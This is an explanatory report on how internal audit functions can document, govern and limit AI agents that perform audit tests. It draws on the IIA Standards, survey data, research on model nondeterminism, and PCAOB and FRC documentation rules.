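# Governing and Documenting the Work of AI Agents in Internal Audit

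## Internal audit and the AI agents that now do part of it

An organisation's internal audit unit checks how well the organisation controls its own affairs. Its staff might test whether a company pays only genuine invoices, or whether former employees can still log in to the payroll system. They report their findings to the managers concerned and to the board. Some units have begun to hand parts of this work to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps, choosing and using software tools as they go.

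The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international membership body, sets the profession's rules. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), "the Standards", took effect in January 2025. The IIA defines internal auditing as an independent and objective service that provides assurance and advice. Assurance is a statement meant to raise someone's confidence that a process works, judged against stated criteria. When auditors give advice, they help managers design or improve a process without giving a verdict on it. The record of the work matters most in assurance because the reader relies on a conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it.

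Internal audit differs from external audit, in which an outside accounting firm examines a company's annual financial statements and gives shareholders an opinion on whether they are fairly stated. Internal auditors usually work for the organisation itself, though some organisations contract the work out, and they can examine anything from cyber security to safety on a building site. External auditors follow different rules, such as the International Standards on Auditing. Much of the writing about AI in auditing concerns external audit, whose rules do not automatically apply to internal audit.

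Each internal audit assignment, called an engagement, has an engagement supervisor, an internal auditor who reviews and approves colleagues' work plan, documentation and final report. The chief audit executive heads the function and is accountable for everything it produces. Chief audit executives may supervise an engagement themselves or delegate the supervision, but they cannot delegate the accountability. Management runs whatever the auditors are examining. The board, usually acting through its audit committee, gives the function its authority. It also receives the function's reports directly, which lets auditors criticise managers in the company that employs them.

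### One engagement, from plan to report

A review of supplier payments at a manufacturer, for example, begins with the internal audit plan, a list of engagements that the chief audit executive draws up according to risk. The auditors find out why supplier payments are on the plan, notify the payments department's managers, and read the policies and the files from earlier reviews. Then they list what could go wrong, such as paying an invoice twice. The Standards require them to consider fraud specifically, so the list also includes payments to an invented supplier.

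Next they write down the objectives and the scope, which lists the factories, months and systems the audit will cover. The chief audit executive must approve both, and any later change to either. If the payments department refuses access to its supplier database, the IIA calls that a scope limitation. The auditors must try to resolve it with management, and if they fail, the chief audit executive must take it to the board.

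The auditors also need criteria, which describe how things ought to be. If the company already has an adequate rule, such as one requiring two people to approve every payment above 10,000 euros, the auditors must use it. If it has none, they must settle on one through discussion with senior management or the board. The auditors finish planning by writing the work program, which lists the tasks, the methods and tools, and the auditors assigned to each task.

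The auditors then begin fieldwork, in which they collect evidence and test controls, for example by taking payments from the ledger and comparing each with its purchase order, delivery note and approvals. When the facts fall short of the criteria, they have a finding. They weigh the findings, discuss remedies with management and reach an engagement conclusion, which the IIA defines as their professional judgment about the findings viewed collectively. If management disagrees, the auditors must try to reach a common understanding, but they need not change their results without a valid reason, and they must follow a set procedure that lets both sides explain their positions. Some months after the report, they check whether management did what it promised.

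Auditors record all of this in workpapers, the documents in the engagement file that show what they did, what evidence they used and what they found. For the payments test, the workpaper might be a spreadsheet with one row per payment, links to the supporting documents, a mark for each check, and the names of the people who did and reviewed the work. If a manager later disputes a finding, the auditor goes back to the workpaper to see what supports it.

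### How the Standards are built

The Standards contain 15 principles and 52 individual standards, in five domains that run from the purpose of internal auditing to the performance of engagements. Apart from the short statement of purpose, each standard has three parts. The first lists the requirements, where "must" marks an unconditional duty. The second covers considerations for implementation, where "should" marks a practice the IIA prefers but does not require, and "may" marks an optional one. The third gives examples of evidence of conformance.

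Standard 13.3, on objectives and scope, is typical. Auditors *must* document the objectives and scope of every engagement. They *should* align those objectives with the business objectives of the activity under review. As evidence, the IIA suggests a planning memorandum, an approved work program or the minutes of stakeholder meetings.

The third layer of the Standards gives examples of evidence of conformance, which the IIA supplies to help functions prepare for quality assessments. The IIA states that these examples are neither requirements nor the only way to demonstrate conformance, though new readers often take them for a checklist. A function may therefore offer a kind of evidence that the IIA never listed, such as the raw log of what an agent did, and a function that holds every listed document may still have missed the requirement. In exceptional circumstances, a function that cannot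 meet a requirement may achieve its intent by other means, provided the chief audit executive documents the reason and tells the appropriate parties.

The glossary of the IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards, published in January 2024, has no entry for AI or for software that acts by itself. Its definition of a work program includes the "tools necessary" and "the internal auditors assigned to perform the tasks". An agent fits more naturally among the tools than among the auditors, even when it does work that an auditor did the year before.

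### What an agent is

*Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, April 2026) is the clearest account of agents written by practising auditors. It comes from the Swiss Federal Audit Office, which audits the federal administration, and describes an agent by its planning, memory and tools. When planning, the agent breaks a large task into smaller ones, checks its own results and revises the next steps. Its short-term memory holds what has come up in the current task, and its long-term memory holds information it can retrieve much later. Tools are other programs the agent can call, such as a database query, a document reader or a script that recalculates a figure. A tool call is one request to a tool, together with the result that comes back.

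Since around the 1960s, auditors have used computer-aided audit tools (CAATs) to search whole ledgers that they previously had to sample. Willig and Schreyer name ACL and IDEA as commercial examples. An auditor still has to select each audit routine, set its parameters, run it and fit the output into the rest of the work. Willig and Schreyer propose keeping the existing routines and having an AI agent select and run them.

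The connection between agent and routine is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic announced in November 2024. Without a common standard, programmers would have to build a separate link between the AI model and every data source or routine. With MCP the steps go roughly like this:

1. The audit team decides which tools exist, what operations each performs and under what conditions an agent may use it.
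2. The auditor states a task in ordinary language.
3. The agent looks up the available tools, selects some and requests their execution through the standard interface.
4. Each tool runs as it always did and returns its output, which the agent can feed into the next tool.
5. The agent assembles the results and passes them to the auditor, who evaluates them.

The article's fullest example is a search through a quarter's journal entries, but a simpler one shows the mechanism just as well. An auditor asks an agent to draft a performance audit report. The agent calls one tool to gather the findings, another to summarise them and a third to translate the text and adapt it to the house style. It turns six findings and four recommendations into a structured draft in four languages for the auditor to correct.

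Willig and Schreyer suggest introducing all this in stages. An agent might start with access to a single document repository, so that the team can judge its output under controlled conditions. Extraction routines and control tests would come next, followed by long chains of tools. They note that each tool call can be logged. However, the audit team decides whether to turn logging on and what to record.

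The workflows in the April article are conceptual, and the article reports only "early experiments" at its own office. The professional rules it discusses are the International Standards on Auditing, which govern audits of financial statements. The article gives good evidence of how an agent could fit into audit work, but its evidence of how well one performs there is weak.

Unlike the chatbots that many auditors already use, an agent selects some of the evidence before the auditor sees it. An auditor who pastes a policy into a chatbot and asks for a summary has chosen the policy and can check the whole summary against it before using it.

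An agent also differs from a fixed script. If a script flags any two payments with the same supplier, amount and date, somebody wrote down every step in advance, a colleague can read the code, and the same data will always produce the same flags. An agent told to "find duplicate payments" may run that same script, then notice that one supplier appears under two spellings, query the supplier file, merge the two entries, run the script again, and clear eleven of the matches as legitimate instalments. The script is still predictable, but the agent might merge and clear differently on a second run. Those are judgments that an auditor used to make or a programmer used to write down beforehand. This variation makes it harder to meet the profession's Standards, which require that another auditor be able to repeat the work.

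Practitioners describe such arrangements in the IIA's *Internal Audit Upskilling for Critical AI Capabilities*, a July 2026 article marked as not formal guidance. John Romano of the accounting firm Baker Tilly compares generative AI to "a really good assistant" and considers agents the more meaningful step. He has seen some internal audit functions begin to use agents to review workpapers and run basic tests. In one test, the agent compares invoices with purchase orders, checks that the signatures and approvals are appropriate, marks up the documents and writes a summary that includes its steps. His firm also uses an agent at the start of the process to request information from the business, review what comes back and tell the owner when something is missing. One agent can also confirm that a set of documents is complete and accurate before another tests it.

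Nancy Hom, who runs data, analytics and AI at the insurer MetLife, goes further in the same article, saying that several agents could carry out the entire audit workflow alongside the auditor. She is describing a possibility, whereas Romano is reporting what he has seen, though he works for a firm that sells audit services and gives no numbers.

### How far adoption has gone

The most quoted survey figures come from the research and advisory company Gartner, which polled people attending its webinars in 2026. Gartner (2026) published the first results in August. Gibson (2026), in *Audit functions use AI, but many lack a formal strategy*, and Markovic (2026), in *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet*, reported a second batch in September. The figures come from different groups of respondents, which the headlines often don't make clear.

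| What respondents reported | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Some use of AI | 93% | 743 audit leaders and auditors |
| Use of AI for audit testing | 30% | the same 743 |
| An AI strategy for audit, at any level | 38% | 161 chief audit executives |
| No start yet on measuring AI's value | 54% | 142 chief audit executives |
| Formal use cases that the department runs routinely | 15% | Markovic gives no sample size |
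| Unclear expectations as an obstacle to using AI | 48% | Markovic gives no sample size |

The group behind the 93% is slightly uncertain. Gibson attributes the figure to the 161 chief audit executives, while Markovic attributes it to "audit leaders and auditors", which fits the larger poll. Even with a random sample of 161, the 38% would have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points.

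These samples were not random, however. The accounting news site Going Concern points out in *Audit Leaders Currently in the “Throw AI at the Wall …”* that the 743 had signed up for a webinar on prioritising AI use cases in audit. People with no interest in AI would mostly have stayed away, so the 93% is best treated as a figure for auditors who were already curious about it. Going Concern adds that Gartner sells its own AI tool.

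Sixty per cent of the 743 in the sample used AI for preparatory work such as research and brainstorming about risks, and the same share used it to draft audit issues, ratings or reports. Only half as many used it for testing, and Gartner found 12% using it for quality assurance reviews. AI was therefore used most for preparation and writing, where an auditor can read the output and fix it. Markovic points out that an error in testing is more serious, because testing changes the conclusions in the report.

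Most of this use is also informal. Gibson reports that about half of respondents described individual, ad hoc use of one or more tools. Among chief audit executives, 39% were developing a strategy and 23% had none. Respondents named unclear expectations most often as an obstacle, followed by variation in how individual auditors use the tools, and both ranked above problems with the technology itself. If each auditor in a department uses AI differently, the supervisor has no common form of record to review, and I expect agents to make that problem worse before they make it better.

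Other surveys found a broadly similar pattern. In late 2025 the IIA's research foundation surveyed 373 senior internal audit leaders in North America for the IIA's *Internal Audit and AI-Enabled Fraud*. According to the IIA's summary, 35% made extensive use of AI in planning and 35% in reporting, but only 19% in fieldwork. A further 39% used it occasionally in fieldwork, bringing the total to 58%. That is nearly twice Gartner's 30% for testing, but the two figures are compatible because fieldwork includes interviews and reading as well as testing, and one auditor using AI to summarise one contract would count as occasional use.

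CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication for accountants, reported three more sets of results in autumn 2026, and they measure three different things:

- O'Bannon (2026), in *Internal Auditors Eye Broader AI Use*, reported in October that 38.2% of internal audit professionals saw planning and risk assessment as the place where AI could create most value. That is an opinion about potential. The survey came from Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software.
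- Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, put use of AI at 90% of internal audit functions in November. Loupe's second figure, that 77% include AI assessments in their audit plans, concerns audits *of* AI elsewhere in the organisation.
- Bramwell (2026), in *More Internal Audit Teams Are Embracing AI*, covered a December report in which adoption was growing along with worry about falling behind. The report's publisher, Optro, in *Internal Audit's Evolution from Watchdog to Strategic Partner Reaches an AI Crossroads* (2026), said that 56% of teams name an AI lag as their top strategic risk.

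Optro, formerly AuditBoard, sells software for audit, risk and compliance teams and was the research partner for the IIA foundation's survey. A vendor gains when customers fear they are falling behind, so the 56% calls for more caution than a simple count of users would. For Optro's earlier report, *Focus on the Future 2026*, a research firm surveyed 213 internal audit leaders in 2025, and only 39% thought AI would significantly transform the profession within five years. The questions differ, so the two results do not establish that attitudes changed.

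None of these percentages measures the use of agents specifically. The 93% would include both someone who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph and someone whose agent tests ten thousand invoices. Gartner's 30% covers any use of AI for testing, so it is an upper limit on the share of those 743 people who use agents for testing. The actual share is probably much lower. The evidence on agents in particular still consists of forecasts and testimony like Romano's. *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, 2026) cites an estimate by the four largest accounting firms that agents will contribute 20 to 30 per cent of a typical financial audit by 2029. The estimate is for external audit, and the firms have a commercial stake in it.

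### Who reads the record

The engagement supervisor is the first person to read an agent's records, and reads them most closely. Supervisors have always approved work they did not watch, but they could ask the auditor why a certain payment looked acceptable, and the auditor could usually remember. An agent asked the same question afterwards will give an answer that may not match what happened during the test, so the supervisor needs a record made at the time.

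Board members rarely read workpapers. They decide how far to trust a statement such as "payment controls are satisfactory" based on reports and the chief audit executive's account of how the function is doing. They cannot tell from the statement's wording whether an agent did most of the testing behind it.

Finally, an independent assessor must carry out an external quality assessment at least every five years. The assessor judges whether the internal audit function conforms with the Standards, relying on evidence the function can show. An assessor may open the supplier payments file years after the engagement closed. By then, the auditor who instructed the agent may have left and the function may have replaced the model, and the assessor will have only the file as evidence.

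## Deciding what the record of an agent's work must prove

The assessor who opens that supplier payments file will judge it mainly against Standard 14.1, which covers the information auditors gather, and Standard 14.6, which covers how they document it. An audit function that uses agents has to work out what each standard requires for a test that no auditor carried out by hand.

### What auditors must document and what they should

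Standard 14.1 requires auditors to gather information that is relevant, reliable and sufficient. Relevant information fits the engagement's objectives and scope and contributes to its results. An agent with access to a whole document store can easily open documents outside the scope, and nobody will notice unless the record shows which ones it opened.

Reliable information is factual and current. The IIA considers it stronger when an auditor obtained it directly or from an independent source, when other information corroborates it, or when it comes from a well-controlled system. If an agent pulls payments from the ledger with a query that anyone can read, the extract is about as direct as one an auditor pulls with a script. An agent's summary of a contract is weaker, because the model may have dropped or altered something. The contract is still the evidence, and the file has to let a reviewer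 trace the summary back to it.

Information is sufficient when it supports the analysis and would let a prudent, informed and competent person "repeat the engagement work program and reach the same conclusions". If the evidence falls short, auditors must decide whether to gather more, and if they cannot get relevant evidence at all, whether to report that as a finding. If an agent skips forty delivery notes because the scans are unreadable and the record doesn't show it, no auditor will make these decisions.

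Standard 14.6 first requires internal auditors to document the information and evidence that support the engagement results. The documentation must allow an informed, prudent internal auditor, or someone similarly competent, to "repeat the work and derive the same engagement results". The IIA's glossary defines engagement results as the findings and the conclusion, sometimes with recommendations or action plans. A second person must therefore be able to reach the same findings and conclusion, but need not reproduce every intermediate step or the wording of a draft.

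Much of what auditors think of as the content of a workpaper is only advisory:

| What the IIA asks for | Standard | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, reliable and sufficient information | 14.1 | Must |
| Documentation that lets a competent person repeat the work and derive the same results | 14.6 | Must |
| Review by the auditors and the engagement supervisor, and approval by the chief audit executive | 14.6 | Must |
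| Retention according to law and policy | 14.6 | Must |
| A work program that identifies the criteria, tasks, methods, tools and assigned internal auditors | 13.6 | Must |
| Details of procedures and sources of data | 14.6 | Should |
| Names or initials of the individuals who performed and supervised the work | 14.6 | Should |

The advisory items still matter, since probably no one could repeat a test without knowing the procedure or where the data came from. An auditor who leaves them out must meet the mandatory requirement some other way.

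When an agent did the testing, it is hard to decide whose name to put in the workpaper. Leaving names out does not in itself breach Standard 14.6. However, the work program must name an internal auditor for each task, so on a plain reading an internal audit function cannot assign a task to an agent alone. If the auditor initials the "performed by" box, a reader will assume that she examined every payment herself, but if she enters the agent's name, the reader has nobody to ask. Although the IIA does not prescribe this layout, it would be more accurate to have separate entries for the auditor who gave the instructions, the agent and version that ran the test, the auditor who checked the output, and the supervisor who approved it.

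### Rerunning, redoing and tracing

Suppose an agent tests 127 supplier payments for a valid approval and a matching delivery note. It reports nine and clears the other 118. Someone who wants to "repeat the work" could do any of these:

- Rerun the agent with the same instructions and the same data, and compare the two sets of decisions.
- Redo the procedure by other means, applying the same criteria to the same 127 payments by hand, with a script or with a different agent.
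- Trace each reported conclusion back along the audit trail to the invoices and approvals that support it.

Reading "repeat" as rerunning the agent fits the rest of the IIA's sentence badly, although it looks like the most literal reading. The IIA asks for someone informed, prudent and competent to repeat the work, and starting a rerun requires none of those qualities. A rerun can also reproduce a mistake exactly. If the agent wrongly accepts approvals from managers who had already left the company, it may accept them again.

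Redoing matches the wording better, because the competent person applies judgment and either reaches the same findings or does not. A strict reader could object that Standard 14.1 refers to repeating the *work program*, which must name the tools, so repeating the work without the agent would mean following a different program. However, the IIA's advisory text in Standard 14.6 describes workpapers as enabling another internal auditor, or an external auditor, to reach the same conclusions, and an external auditor would often not have the same software.

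The duty to document evidence for the results supports tracing, as does the IIA's advice to cross-reference workpapers and record the logical basis for each step. Tracing is the quickest check, but it starts from what the agent reported, so a reviewer can trace all nine reported payments to sound evidence and learn nothing about the 118 that the agent cleared.

### How much an agent's output varies

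Whether a rerun could meet the requirement depends partly on how often an agent does the same thing when given the same task. The agent's language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should give identical answers.

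A language model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times at that setting to Qwen3-235B, a model that anyone can download. They asked about the physicist Richard Feynman and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but the text that followed also differed.

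The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a total. Adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives zero, but subtracting the huge number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. A user cannot see or control who else is using the server. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that one.

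Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar fix in SGLang, software for running a model on one's own servers. An audit function that hosts its own model could therefore remove this source of variation, though the model would run more slowly. If it rents a model, it depends on the supplier to make the fix.

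Even then, the hardware has to stay the same. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the graphics processors can change the responses, especially in models that reason at length before answering. An assessor who reruns a test three years later will probably use different hardware, and the old model may no longer be available.

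Agents make choices beyond the text they write. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting, for a total of 1,140 runs. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. The temperature was 1.0, the usual default, which allows more randomness than the setting used in the Feynman test.

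Yagubyan scored each pair of runs in two ways. The first score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the order of tools matches by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. It averaged 0.87. The second measures how many of the details in the tool calls match, such as search terms and dates, and it averaged 0.69. Details matched less often when instructions were vague, averaging 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous tasks and 0.72 on the others. The final text was identical less than 5% of the time.

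Variation in tool order was associated with errors. Tasks on which a model chose its tools consistently had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Variation in details, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice", did not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls it benign. It may not be benign in auditing, where a query ending on 30 December instead of 31 December could miss an important payment. The models were also much less capable than those on sale in late 2026, and none of the tasks was an audit test. The study is therefore better evidence that agents vary, and that clear instructions help, than of how much a current audit agent would vary.

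Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found a similar pattern on factual questions that require several searches. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each, and took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs. A model was right 82 to 87% of the time on questions where it took at most two sequences, and 41 to 65% of the time where it took four or more. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning, and an auditor could rerun an agent to find the payments that deserve a closer look. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, because even the most consistent runs were wrong 13 to 18% of the time.

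Researchers have not settled on what to measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the consistency of outcomes from the consistency of the path an agent takes, and notes that varying paths complicate compliance audits. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (October 2026) proposes another measure, based on how far runs diverge in meaning at each turn. For the IIA's purposes, consistent outcomes matter most, because the mandatory sentence is about deriving the same results.

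### What variation does to 127 decisions

Small differences add up over a long test. Suppose a rerun reproduces each of the agent's 127 decisions with probability 0.99, and that the decisions are independent. The chance that it matches on all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 127 times:

$$0.99^{127} \approx 0.28$$

The rerun changes an average of 1.27 decisions, but it matches the original completely only about 28% of the time. If the agent repeated each decision with a probability of 0.999, the chance of a complete match would rise to about 88%. Raising that chance to 95% would require a probability of about 0.9996, or about one changed decision in 2,500.

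The 0.99 is the chance that two runs agree on a payment, which is a stricter condition than each run giving its usual yes-or-no answer 99% of the time. Two independent runs that each met the looser condition would agree on a given payment only 98.02% of the time, and on all 127 payments about 8% of the time.

Real decisions aren't independent, however. In Yagubyan's tests, 60% of the divergences began in the first two steps. If an agent starts by treating two spellings of a supplier's name as one company, that choice may affect thirty later decisions. For the same average number of changes, linked decisions make two runs more likely to match completely, but runs that differ will differ on many payments at once.

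A changed decision doesn't always change the engagement results either. If the agent reports nine payments without a valid approval on one run and eight on the next, the auditors may well reach the same finding about weak approvals. But if the payment left out of the second run went to an invented supplier, they have lost a fraud finding. The percentage of matching decisions is the same in both cases, so someone has to look at the payments on which the agent's decision changed.

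### Which kind of repetition the Standards require

Interpreting the IIA's test as a requirement that the procedure can be redone best fits the mandatory wording and still works when the model varies. The test always had to allow for some disagreement, because two competent auditors can differ over whether an explanation is good enough. They need to work from the same evidence and criteria. The same holds when an agent made the original decision, provided the file shows what it examined and what rule it applied.

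That second condition is easy to miss. Suppose the work program requires "a valid approval", and the agent treats an approving email as valid. A colleague who redoes the test but insists on a signature in the payment system will report twenty more payments, even though both followed the work program. To derive the same results, the colleague needs the agent's interpretation of "valid" as well as the criterion. The colleague also needs the list of 127 payments, the decision on each one, and the documents as they stood at the time, because a supplier record may look quite different a year later.

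The IIA requires only that a competent person *could* repeat the work, so nobody has to redo all 127 payments. A supervisor can test this by repeating the work on a selection of them. Tracing makes the test practical because the reviewer can find the evidence for a payment in minutes, but it meets the requirement only if the trail also covers the cleared items. Rerunning the agent remains useful as a test of its stability, but the result does not prove whether the documentation conforms to the Standards.

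Some writers on AI in finance set a much stricter test. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) assumes that regulators demand identical outputs from repeated runs, and by default counts even a small edit as a difference. The IIA's wording does not require identical outputs. The paper also checks for changed facts, figures and citations, which is closer to an auditor's concern. A total that moves from $1.00 million to $1.05 million may change a finding, but a reworded sentence usually won't.

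### Why a saved prompt is not enough

*AI Prompting for Internal Auditors*, which the IIA published in August 2026 with chatbots in mind, recommends keeping the prompt (the instruction typed into the AI system) as part of the audit trail. It advises auditors to document how they validated and reviewed the output, and to clearly separate AI-assisted analysis from their own conclusions. It also advises them to define the use of AI in the function's methodology, be ready to explain AI-supported results in plain language, and disclose the use of AI where appropriate. The IIA issued this advice for information only, so it does not carry the force of the Standards.

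Separating analysis from conclusions in a workpaper helps the reviewer. Someone can check the statement "The model found no approval for payment 84" against the payment system, but "Payment 84 breached the policy" is a judgment for which an auditor must take responsibility. If the workpaper mixes the two, the supervisor cannot tell whether anyone made that judgment or just left the model's sentence in place.

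An auditor can document a simple chatbot task well by saving the prompt, the attachment and the answer. In one of the IIA's sample prompts, the auditor asks a model to extract the number, supplier, date and total from 20 invoices, flag unclear amounts instead of guessing, and give the source text for each figure. A reviewer with the invoices and the resulting table can check every row, even if the model might word its notes differently next time.

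The prompt becomes less informative as the task grows. Another sample exercise uses four prompts in a row, each building on the previous answer, so the last prompt makes little sense without the rest of the conversation. In a further example, the auditor asks for a Python script to find duplicate invoice numbers and missing second approvals. The script matters more than the prompt in that case because the script tests the payments.

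An agent's prompt may state only a goal, such as "Test these supplier payments for valid approvals." It doesn't show which database the agent queried, which documents it failed to open, how it interpreted "valid" or why it cleared payment 84. These details arise only during the run and may differ if the saved prompt is sent again. The internal audit function therefore needs a log of the original run with enough detail to recover the evidence and the decisions.

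The IIA asks auditors to validate AI output so that it remains "auditable and reproducible". The saved prompt and source nearly meet both aims for a chatbot's answer to a single question. But an audit function usually cannot promise that an agent's model will produce the same text or take the same steps again, so "reproducible" makes sense for an agent only if it refers to the audit result.

### What external auditors may leave out

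External auditors have their own, more detailed documentation rules, and their regulators have thought harder about how much is too much.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1215*, whose latest amendments take effect on 15 December 2026, requires the file to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. The IIA's wording is more demanding, because it requires that the reader could repeat the work and get the same results. The PCAOB is stricter about names. It requires the documentation to show who performed the work, who reviewed it and when, whereas the IIA only recommends names in the workpapers.

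The PCAOB also requires auditors to identify the items they inspected, though they can sometimes do so with a rule instead of a list. An auditor who examined every check over $10,000 from October's disbursements journal can record that rule, because anyone who applies it will get the same checks. If an agent picks payments because they "look unusual," the file needs the actual list, because a reader can't reliably reproduce the selection from that description. The PCAOB expects more documentation for procedures that involve more judgment.

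When the PCAOB adopted the original standard in 2004, some commenters feared that they would have to write down every conversation and passing thought. In explaining its decision, the PCAOB said the standard did not require this. Auditors need not document each interim conclusion. They may also leave out information that at first seemed to contradict their conclusion but turned out to be wrong or incomplete, provided they resolved the matter satisfactorily by getting complete and correct information.

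An internal audit function could borrow that principle to avoid filing every sentence a model generates, but it should be careful with cleared items. When an agent rather than an auditor resolves an apparent exception, no competent person has yet judged the explanation, so the supervisor needs to see it to know whether the resolution was satisfactory. The PCAOB does not accept an oral explanation alone as proof of undocumented work, and an account that an agent generates months after doing the work deserves no more trust than an oral explanation.

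The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the UK. Its guidance *AI in audit* (2025) explains how the FRC's expectations relate to ISA (UK) 230, the UK version of the international standard on audit documentation. The guidance separates what a firm can document once, centrally, from what belongs in each audit file. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more it can document centrally. The firm might keep the tool's design, testing and training material in one place. Each audit file would briefly record what the tool does, its version, the data or prompts that the team entered, why the tool was suitable, and how the team used the output.

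Some uses of AI may need no record in the file. The FRC's examples of AI that does not itself perform an audit procedure include chatbots that answer questions about the firm's methodology and tools that write first drafts of workpapers. If an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the audit report and the significant matters without knowing about such a tool, the team may not have to document it. The team may also be able to document less about a tool that helps assess risk if the team checks every output against the cited source. The FRC warns that excessive documentation takes time away from work that would improve the audit more.

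The FRC leaves it to professional judgment whether a team that has run a tool several times documents key aspects of every run or only of the final one. For a search that the auditor was still refining, the last run is probably enough. But if four runs of an agent flag a payment and the fifth clears it, documenting only the fifth would hide a disagreement that, on Mehta's evidence, is a sign of possible error. An internal audit function would do better to record how many times it ran the agent and which decisions changed.

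In March 2026 the FRC followed up with its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which the regulator's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The guidance treats unjustified inconsistency with earlier outputs as a deficiency, alongside invented information, omissions, distortions and faulty reasoning. To reduce inconsistency, a firm can have a model attempt the same task several times, then have a person or another model choose or combine the results. The FRC also suggests having the system record its goal, current state and key intermediate outputs. This is meant to stop the agent drifting from its task, but the record could also help a reviewer.

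One of the FRC's worked examples shows when a fairly brief record is enough. An AI tool reads a company's sales contracts, scores each one for risk and selects the high scorers for testing. The auditors record why the tool was suitable, which contracts it selected, the risk indicators in each, and the tests they performed. The FRC does not ask them to record why the tool passed over each of the other contracts. The tool only selects contracts for people to test, and the firm has judged how much assurance it can take from that selection, along with any other work on revenue. By contrast, when the agent testing the 127 supplier payments clears 118 of them, the clearance is the test result. If no auditor examines those payments again, the file has to include the reason for each decision.

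## Deciding what agents may do and who answers for them

Before an agent clears 118 payments, someone has to decide that it may clear payments at all. In many audit functions nobody has, to judge by the 15% of departments that, according to Markovic, routinely run formal AI use cases. A chief audit executive who wants to settle the matter has six things to do, roughly in this order:

1. List the agents in use.
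2. Approve each one for named tasks.
3. Set the tools and data each may reach.
4. Set the points at which a person must approve.
5. Name the person who answers for each agent.
6. Write the rules into the audit methodology.

Two of the Standards support this sequence, though none prescribes it. Standard 10.3 requires the chief audit executive to regularly evaluate the function's technology, train auditors when introducing new technology, and work with the organisation's IT and information security staff. Standard 9.3 requires the chief audit executive to establish methodologies (the function's own policies and procedures) and update them when something significant changes.

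### Listing agents and approving their tasks

The IT department's purchase records will not list every agent, because auditors can now build their own. At an insurer with 700 employees and two internal auditors, one of the auditors built two agents in Microsoft's Copilot. One gathers material for planning an engagement, and the other checks whether company policies have an owner, an approval, a recent review and correct spelling.

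The insurer's story comes from the Chartered IIA's *Artificial Intelligence and Internal Audit*, which contains four auditors' accounts of their own work, two of them from this insurer. The Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, did not validate the accounts or name the organisations. It produced the paper after a September 2025 roundtable with Diligent, which sells governance software. The accounts are informative about what the auditors built and what went wrong, but they are weak evidence of how much time the auditors saved.

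A useful list gives each agent's owner, model version, tools, data, approved tasks and next review date. Approval should be for specific tasks, because the same agent can be safe for one job and unsafe for another. When the insurer's agent reports that a policy names its owner, an auditor can confirm it by opening the document. If a colleague asked the same agent which supplier contracts were unfavourable, the auditor could not check the answer so quickly. An easy test before approval is to run the agent on a finished engagement, where the auditors already know the answers.

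### Limiting tools and data

Under the security principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access a task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. Willig and Schreyer recommend it for audit agents, along with an explicit set of approved tools. An agent testing last quarter's supplier payments needs to read those payments, the delivery notes and the approvals, but it does not need to change the ledger, send email or open the payroll.

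This principle is hard to apply in internal audit because auditors have unusually wide access. Under the Standards, the board and senior management should support unrestricted access to the data, records and people the function's mandate requires. An agent that runs under an auditor's login inherits all of that auditor's access, so each agent needs its own read-only account.

Someone also has to close that account. The IIA's *Conformance Readiness Assessment Tool* (2024), a guide to what changed in the new Standards, advises revoking digital permissions when auditors no longer need the data and periodically checking who still needs it. This advice is about people, but an agent's permissions are probably more likely to be forgotten, because agents don't resign and so no leaver's checklist prompts anyone to remove their access.

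Least privilege can cause auditors to miss a finding. For example, a common test for invented suppliers compares suppliers' bank accounts with employees', and an agent without payroll data cannot run it. The supervisor could give the agent a list of employee numbers and bank account numbers for that test only, without names or salaries.

Narrow access can also improve results. The insurer's planning agent often failed to find internal documents, or made things up, until the auditor put the relevant material in dedicated folders. The policy agent works only on documents in one folder, though the auditor does not say whether permissions or just instructions keep it there. Permissions are the stronger control, because an agent told to stay in one folder may still open any other folder its account can access.

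Each of the three stages in which Willig and Schreyer would widen an agent's access brings a new way to fail:

- With one tool, such as a document search, the agent may summarise badly, but an auditor can compare the summary with the source.
- With several tools, it can take a figure from a document and compare it with an entry in a financial table. It may now choose the wrong entry even if both tools work properly.
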